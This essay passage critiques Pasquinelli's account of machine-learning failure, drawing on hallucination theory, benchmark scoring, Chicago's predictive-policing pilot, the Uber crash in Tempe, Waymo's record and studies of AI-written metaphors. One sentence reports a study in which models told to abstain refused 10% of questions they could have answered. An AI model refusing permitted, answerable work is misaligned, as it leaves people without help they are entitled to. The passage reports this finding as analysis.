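Even when both conditions hold, people must still choose the acceptable error rate, and the test may be imprecise for a small group. If 100 of the 10,000 test cases come from such a group, its margin is 13.6 points, ten times as wide as the overall one, and the model may also work worst for that group. Testers can narrow the margin if they choose to collect more cases from the group.

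### Why language models make things up

The closest modern theorem to Pasquinelli's claim concerns hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate them to errors in an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Half the statements in this task come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can sort them if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

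err ≥ 2 · err<sub>sort</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here err is the share of false statements among those the model generates, err<sub>sort</sub> is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's output and the training text land above the threshold. The result matters when there are many more ways to be wrong than right and δ is small. Ordinary training on text tends to keep δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the loss. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so a model can generate falsehoods even without bad data.

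Birthdays are the standard example, since no pattern lets anyone work out a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 out of 100 bird sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, the share of facts seen once helps estimate how many facts are missing from the data. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, so for a perfectly calibrated model the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million.

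This supports the idea of built-in error, but Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", meaning models that have completed only the first stage of training. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. It escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated to ordinary text, which most users would not mind.

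Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still guess because of how they are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know". If a model has a 50% chance of being right, guessing earns half a point on average and abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would lose four points on average. This part of the error comes from a scoring rule that people wrote and can change.

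A model told to abstain when evidence is missing may also refuse questions it could answer. In a small test of three older models, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that this instruction eliminated false answers from two of them, but both then refused 10% of the questions they could have answered.

In a theoretical paper in *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) show that a model which produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, and that more data alone can't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing such statements. They assume that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. These assumptions suit facts like people's birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has seen many sums can work out a new one.

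Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study an idealised game in which an algorithm sees correct examples from an unknown language, one at a time, and must produce new ones. If the collection of possible languages is countable, meaning that they can be numbered, an earlier theorem guarantees that some algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes. The languages that computer programs can define form such a collection. For some larger collections, Panigrahi and colleagues prove that errors must continue at a fixed rate forever. Learning from examples therefore doesn't always entail permanent error, although an algorithm may make a huge number of mistakes before it stops making them.

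Current models still make many mistakes. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in late 2026, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but led the overall index, with 54 against Fable's 46, because the index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. These figures imply that Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and Gemini at most about 12%, so Gemini more often gave no answer instead of a wrong one.

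A different problem is whether models answer easy questions consistently. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best score was 92.4%. This standard is demanding because a model with a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 90% chance of doing so 100 times in a row. When another program can check each answer, as with computer-checked proofs, people can discard the wrong ones.

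### Correlation and predictive policing

Pasquinelli calls the confusion of correlation with causation a "human fallacy". That seems right for most models, which output a number without identifying causes. But in the same passage he places illusory causal relations "in the mind of AI", which moves the blame to the machine. The first description is better because it directs attention to how institutions use the number.

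Many uses of prediction need no causal knowledge. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used records of births and deaths from Breslau to estimate how many people of each age were alive. He estimated 445 aged 40 and 436 aged 41, which suggests that about 2% of 40-year-olds died within a year. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* recounts, Halley used such odds to price annuities, which pay a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies. The English government was charging everyone fourteen times the annual payment, which was too little for the young and too much for the old. Halley could set better prices without knowing why anyone died, because selling an annuity has little effect on how long the buyer lives. A doctor who wanted the people of Breslau to live longer would have needed to know the causes of their deaths.

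Police who act on a forecast are in the same position as the doctor. Pasquinelli argues that the illusion of causation helps justify predictive policing, and follows McQuillan in warning of preemption, action meant to prevent a predicted outcome. The essay gives no example, but there is one from Chicago, where police in 2013 piloted a list of 426 people whom a statistical model rated as most likely to be involved in gun violence. The names were passed to local commanders for preventive action. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They found that people on the list were no less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting, but were more likely to be arrested for one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects.

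This could go wrong in Chicago even if nobody believed that a high score caused violence, because the police knew who had high scores but not which action would reduce the risk. The arrests also make the forecast harder to check. If officers look for suspects on the list, they will find more of them there, and the model may then seem more accurate than it was. If a preventive visit works, the forecast will seem wrong. In both cases the police have changed the population used to test the model, so Hoeffding's guarantee no longer applies.

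Pasquinelli also objects that automated preemption shuts people out of collective decisions. This objection doesn't depend on any statistical error. Even if a city had an accurate model and good evidence about what prevents shootings, its residents could still object that they hadn't been consulted.

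## Minorities, anomalies and inventions: what does not fit past patterns

A police forecast is useful only if next year's shootings resemble last year's. *How a Machine Learns and Fails* ends its inventory of errors with cases that resemble nothing before them. Pasquinelli calls the inability to detect or predict a "unique anomaly" the "ultimate limit" of AI. His examples of such anomalies are a new metaphor, a new joke and a mysterious object in the middle of the road.

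These things are new in different ways. A handwritten 7 that the digit reader has not seen before is an unseen instance. Training is meant to prepare the network for such instances, and it read 96.6% of its unfamiliar test digits correctly. If someone writes the letter A on an envelope, the A belongs to an unseen category, for which the network has no output. If the Postal Service decides to put letters in its codes, that creates a new rule, and the A becomes correct. The mysterious object in the road belongs to an unseen category, while a new metaphor, as Pasquinelli understands it, brings a new rule, and a machine might handle one but fail at the other.

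### Rare is not the same as new

Pasquinelli also lists social minorities here. Amazon's voice assistant has trouble with Scottish accents, and Amazon's delivery service bypassed Black neighbourhoods, as David Ingold and Spencer Soper reported for Bloomberg in 2016. But Scottish accents are centuries old, so an assistant that can't follow them has probably learned from too few Scottish recordings. This is data bias, and more recordings should help.

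The delivery example is what Crawford calls an allocation harm, not a failure of recognition. Amazon knew where these neighbourhoods were and had customers in them. A company can forecast demand in a district well and still decide not to serve it, so a program that was better at spotting anomalies would not have changed the outcome.

### Noticing without naming

A program can detect that something is unfamiliar without being able to classify it. In the school example, eight-year-olds averaged 128 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If a clerk enters 320 cm for one of them, that is (320 − 128)/5 = 38.4 standard deviations above the average, so the program can flag the entry even if it has no category for typing errors.

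The threshold is hard to set. If the program flags everything more than three standard deviations from the average, and heights follow a bell curve, it will also flag about 27 of every 10,000 children just because they are very tall or very short. A lower threshold catches more typing errors but also flags more correct heights. This affects minorities, because a program that treats anything rare as suspect will keep flagging the same people.

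Some errors also look ordinary. If the clerk enters 128 cm for the wrong child, checking how far the value is from the average won't reveal the mistake. People can also design inputs to exploit a model's weaknesses, which Pasquinelli rightly mentions as a security problem. So unfamiliar inputs can be detected, but not reliably, and false alarms can do harm, for example by making a car brake hard in traffic for no reason.

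### The crash in Tempe

Pasquinelli writes that self-driving cars have already killed people because they failed to detect something new, but doesn't name a crash. Pasquinelli and Joler repeat the claim and imagine a car that can't tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag. The obvious case to check is the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car struck her in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

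The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a record of how the software labelled Herzberg and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
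| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. As she walked steadily across the road, it therefore kept treating her as a new object that appeared stationary. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

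The car could have stopped without the right label. At 3.9 seconds before the crash, it was about 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 45 miles per hour. Stopping would have taken roughly 42 metres within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. But the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. The design also ruled out emergency braking that would only soften an unavoidable crash, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

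The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car.

Pasquinelli is half right about this crash. The software had to assign Herzberg to one of a few fixed categories, and she died partly because none of them fit her for long. But the sensors detected her in time, and a person crossing in the middle of a block is not a unique anomaly. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the revised version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a crash its engineers had already studied, and it doesn't show how the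 software would have handled a situation they hadn't anticipated.

### Driverless cars in 2026

Driverless cars have since encountered many unexpected situations. Waymo, which runs the largest US service, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

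The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own count of crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The result ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, almost exactly Waymo's figure. Any trouble these cars have with unfamiliar situations hasn't made them more dangerous than human drivers on city streets.

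Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide.

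Construction closures are a familiar category, but each has a different layout and suspends the usual rules of the road for a few hours. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the regulator nevertheless cited "recurring incursions". So the failure had recurred, which a low average crash rate can easily hide. Sataua also notes that remote staff can help a Waymo car in difficulty. This is a sensible way to handle the unfamiliar, but it only works if the car detects that it needs help.

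### Could a model write "I is another"?

Pasquinelli thinks that the limit on detecting the new is also a limit on creating it. The argument has three steps:

1. A model reproduces the statistical frequencies of old data.
2. A new metaphor has no frequency in old data.
3. Therefore no model could produce one, and a machine that analysed a million newspapers would never write Arthur Rimbaud's line "I is another".

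For support, Pasquinelli quotes the semiotician Umberto Eco, who wrote in *Semiotics and the Philosophy of Language* that "no algorithm exists for the metaphor". Eco thought that a new metaphor breaks one rule and invents another. But he was thinking of a computer that follows precise instructions, and nobody gives a language model instructions for making metaphors. Pasquinelli acknowledges that the remark predates machine learning.

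The weak point is the word "frequencies". Rimbaud's line as a whole may have had no frequency before he wrote it, but its words did. A language model builds a sentence one word at a time, so

P(I is another) = P(I) × P(is | I) × P(another | I is).

If these probabilities are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.001, the model will write the line about once in 100 million attempts, even if no one has ever written it before. Most long sentences that a language model produces are new in this modest way. (The experiment itself is no longer possible with an ordinary model, because Rimbaud's line is now all over the training data. A million newspapers would also have been a poor education for Rimbaud.)

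The model in this example has no way to pick the one brilliant line out of 100 million mostly bad ones. Pasquinelli comes close to saying so when he asks whether AI can invent metaphors in a "consistent and non-random way". His other evidence is weaker. He points to the predictable style of the portraits that the Obvious collective made with AI, one of which sold at Christie's for $432,500, but a few examples can't establish what a technique is unable to do.

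Machines can select among new options when success can be measured. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to a reward more likely. Search lets it compare many possible continuations before it chooses. AlphaGo combined the two. It first learned to imitate human moves and then improved by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. In 2016, three years before Pasquinelli's essay, it won its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol after playing a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. A program that judged moves by their resemblance to old games would have been less likely to play it.

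The same approach has produced new mathematics. In 2022 Google DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, a program that searched for faster ways to multiply two tables of numbers by playing a game that gave higher rewards for shorter methods. For two four-by-four tables, the textbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaTensor found one that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

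Nobody had written down that method before, so it did not appear in old data either. If it still lies "within the borders" of what was known because it only adds and multiplies, then Strassen's method does too.

Pasquinelli has a good reply to this. People posed the problem, and a computer can check the answer by multiplying it out. A method of calculation can be entirely new and still obey the old rules, but a great metaphor has to change how readers see something, and perhaps the standard by which they judge it, and no program can check that. If developers rewarded a model for pleasing today's readers, it would learn their current taste, and a line that would change that taste might well score badly.

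But this reply proves less than the essay claims, because human poets work without a checker too. Readers judge their work, sometimes decades later. The lack of a test makes it hard to train a machine to invent artistic rules and hard to show that it has done so, but it doesn't make the invention impossible.

Smaller metaphors are easier to test. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for things such as the most boring class they had ever sat through. Some wrote alone. Others first saw five suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A third group wrote their own metaphors and used the model only for help with the explanation. Another 351 people then rated the results from 0 to 100 without knowing whether AI had been used.

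With AI suggestions, native English speakers scored about 4.8 points higher for novelty and surprise. Non-native speakers gained less than a point, which could be chance. Both groups gained three to four points for aptness and clarity. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI ideas improve the weakest metaphors but not the best. That is too strong for the native speakers, whose most original metaphors gained 4.5 points, compared with 7.5 for their least original. The raters evidently found the machine's suggestions fresh enough, but people chose and edited them, and a good joke about a boring class is much less inventive than Rimbaud's poetry.

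### Galton's regression and what it leaves behind

Pasquinelli concludes more broadly that machine learning normalises, and he supports this with the history of the word "regression". In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton measured people's heights and noticed that very tall parents tend to have children who are tall, but less so, a pattern called regression towards the mean. Pasquinelli treats it as a technique of machine learning with social consequences.

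It is really a consequence of imperfect correlation. If *r* is the correlation between *x* and *y*, the best straight-line prediction is

predicted *y* − mean of *y* = *r* · (σ<sub>*y*</sub>/σ<sub>*x*</sub>) · (*x* − mean of *x*),

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose that parents and children have the same spread of heights and *r* is 0.5. Parents 10 cm above average will then have children who are on average 5 cm above it. It also works backwards, since children 10 cm above average have parents who are on average only 5 cm above it. Nothing is pulling the population together, and each generation can be as varied as the last.

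"Regression" now means predicting any continuous number, and the prediction needn't be near the average. For example, the straight line fitted to children's heights predicted 320 cm for an adult. Pasquinelli's example of normalisation, face recognition that favours light skin, isn't regression towards the mean either. It more likely comes from an unbalanced set of training pictures.

The idea is still partly right. At a correlation of 0.5, linear predictions spread only half as widely as the outcomes. If exam marks follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, about 2,275 of every 100,000 students will score 80 or more. The predictions have a standard deviation of only 5, so a prediction of 80 is four standard deviations above the average, and only about three students in 100,000 will get one that high. A university that admits people on predicted marks of at least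 80 will therefore turn away nearly all of the students who would have reached that mark. The mistake is the university's rather than the model's, because the university treats a cautious estimate as the mark the student would actually get.

### Does AI make writing more alike?

A language model can draw at random from many possible answers, so it doesn't have to output an average, but in practice it often gives the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. They also gave the models 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave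 similar answers, and two from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found several weaknesses in Jiang and colleagues' evidence. Time was one of the least varied of twelve topics. Answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they look alike even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and people might also compare time to a river. Changing the prompt was enough to make the answers more varied.

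Newer models still use the river metaphor despite the criticism. It appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 of these models, and in 85.1% of the answers that offered a single metaphor. The dispute is mostly about how to describe the remaining answers and what to do about them.

Dong and Yakura compared models with people on a different task, writing metaphors. They gave three models the backgrounds of the human writers, such as age, education and first language, and set them the same task. Every set of machine metaphors was less varied than every human set. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the variety of people writing alone. When they made a weaker model's output more random, it became more varied, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

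People who used AI suggestions also wrote metaphors that were more alike. Those who had their own idea first and used AI only for the explanation kept nearly all of their variety, although their explanations became more similar in style. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* summarises older experiments with similar results, including one set in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4 did.

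 That summary, in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), also covers stories and brainstorming, with similar results.

Pasquinelli means more by normalisation than a loss of variety, since a norm usually reflects the habits of a particular group. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people in India and the United States write about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian writers towards Western styles and saved the Americans more effort. This is the closest experimental support for the essay's claim, because the writing became more alike by moving towards one group's habits.

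All of this can happen even if the machine is capable of novelty. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, AI suggestions raised the average writer's ratings but made the collection as a whole less varied. Each writer therefore had a good reason to accept the suggestions, and nothing prompted them to notice that everyone else was getting similar ones.
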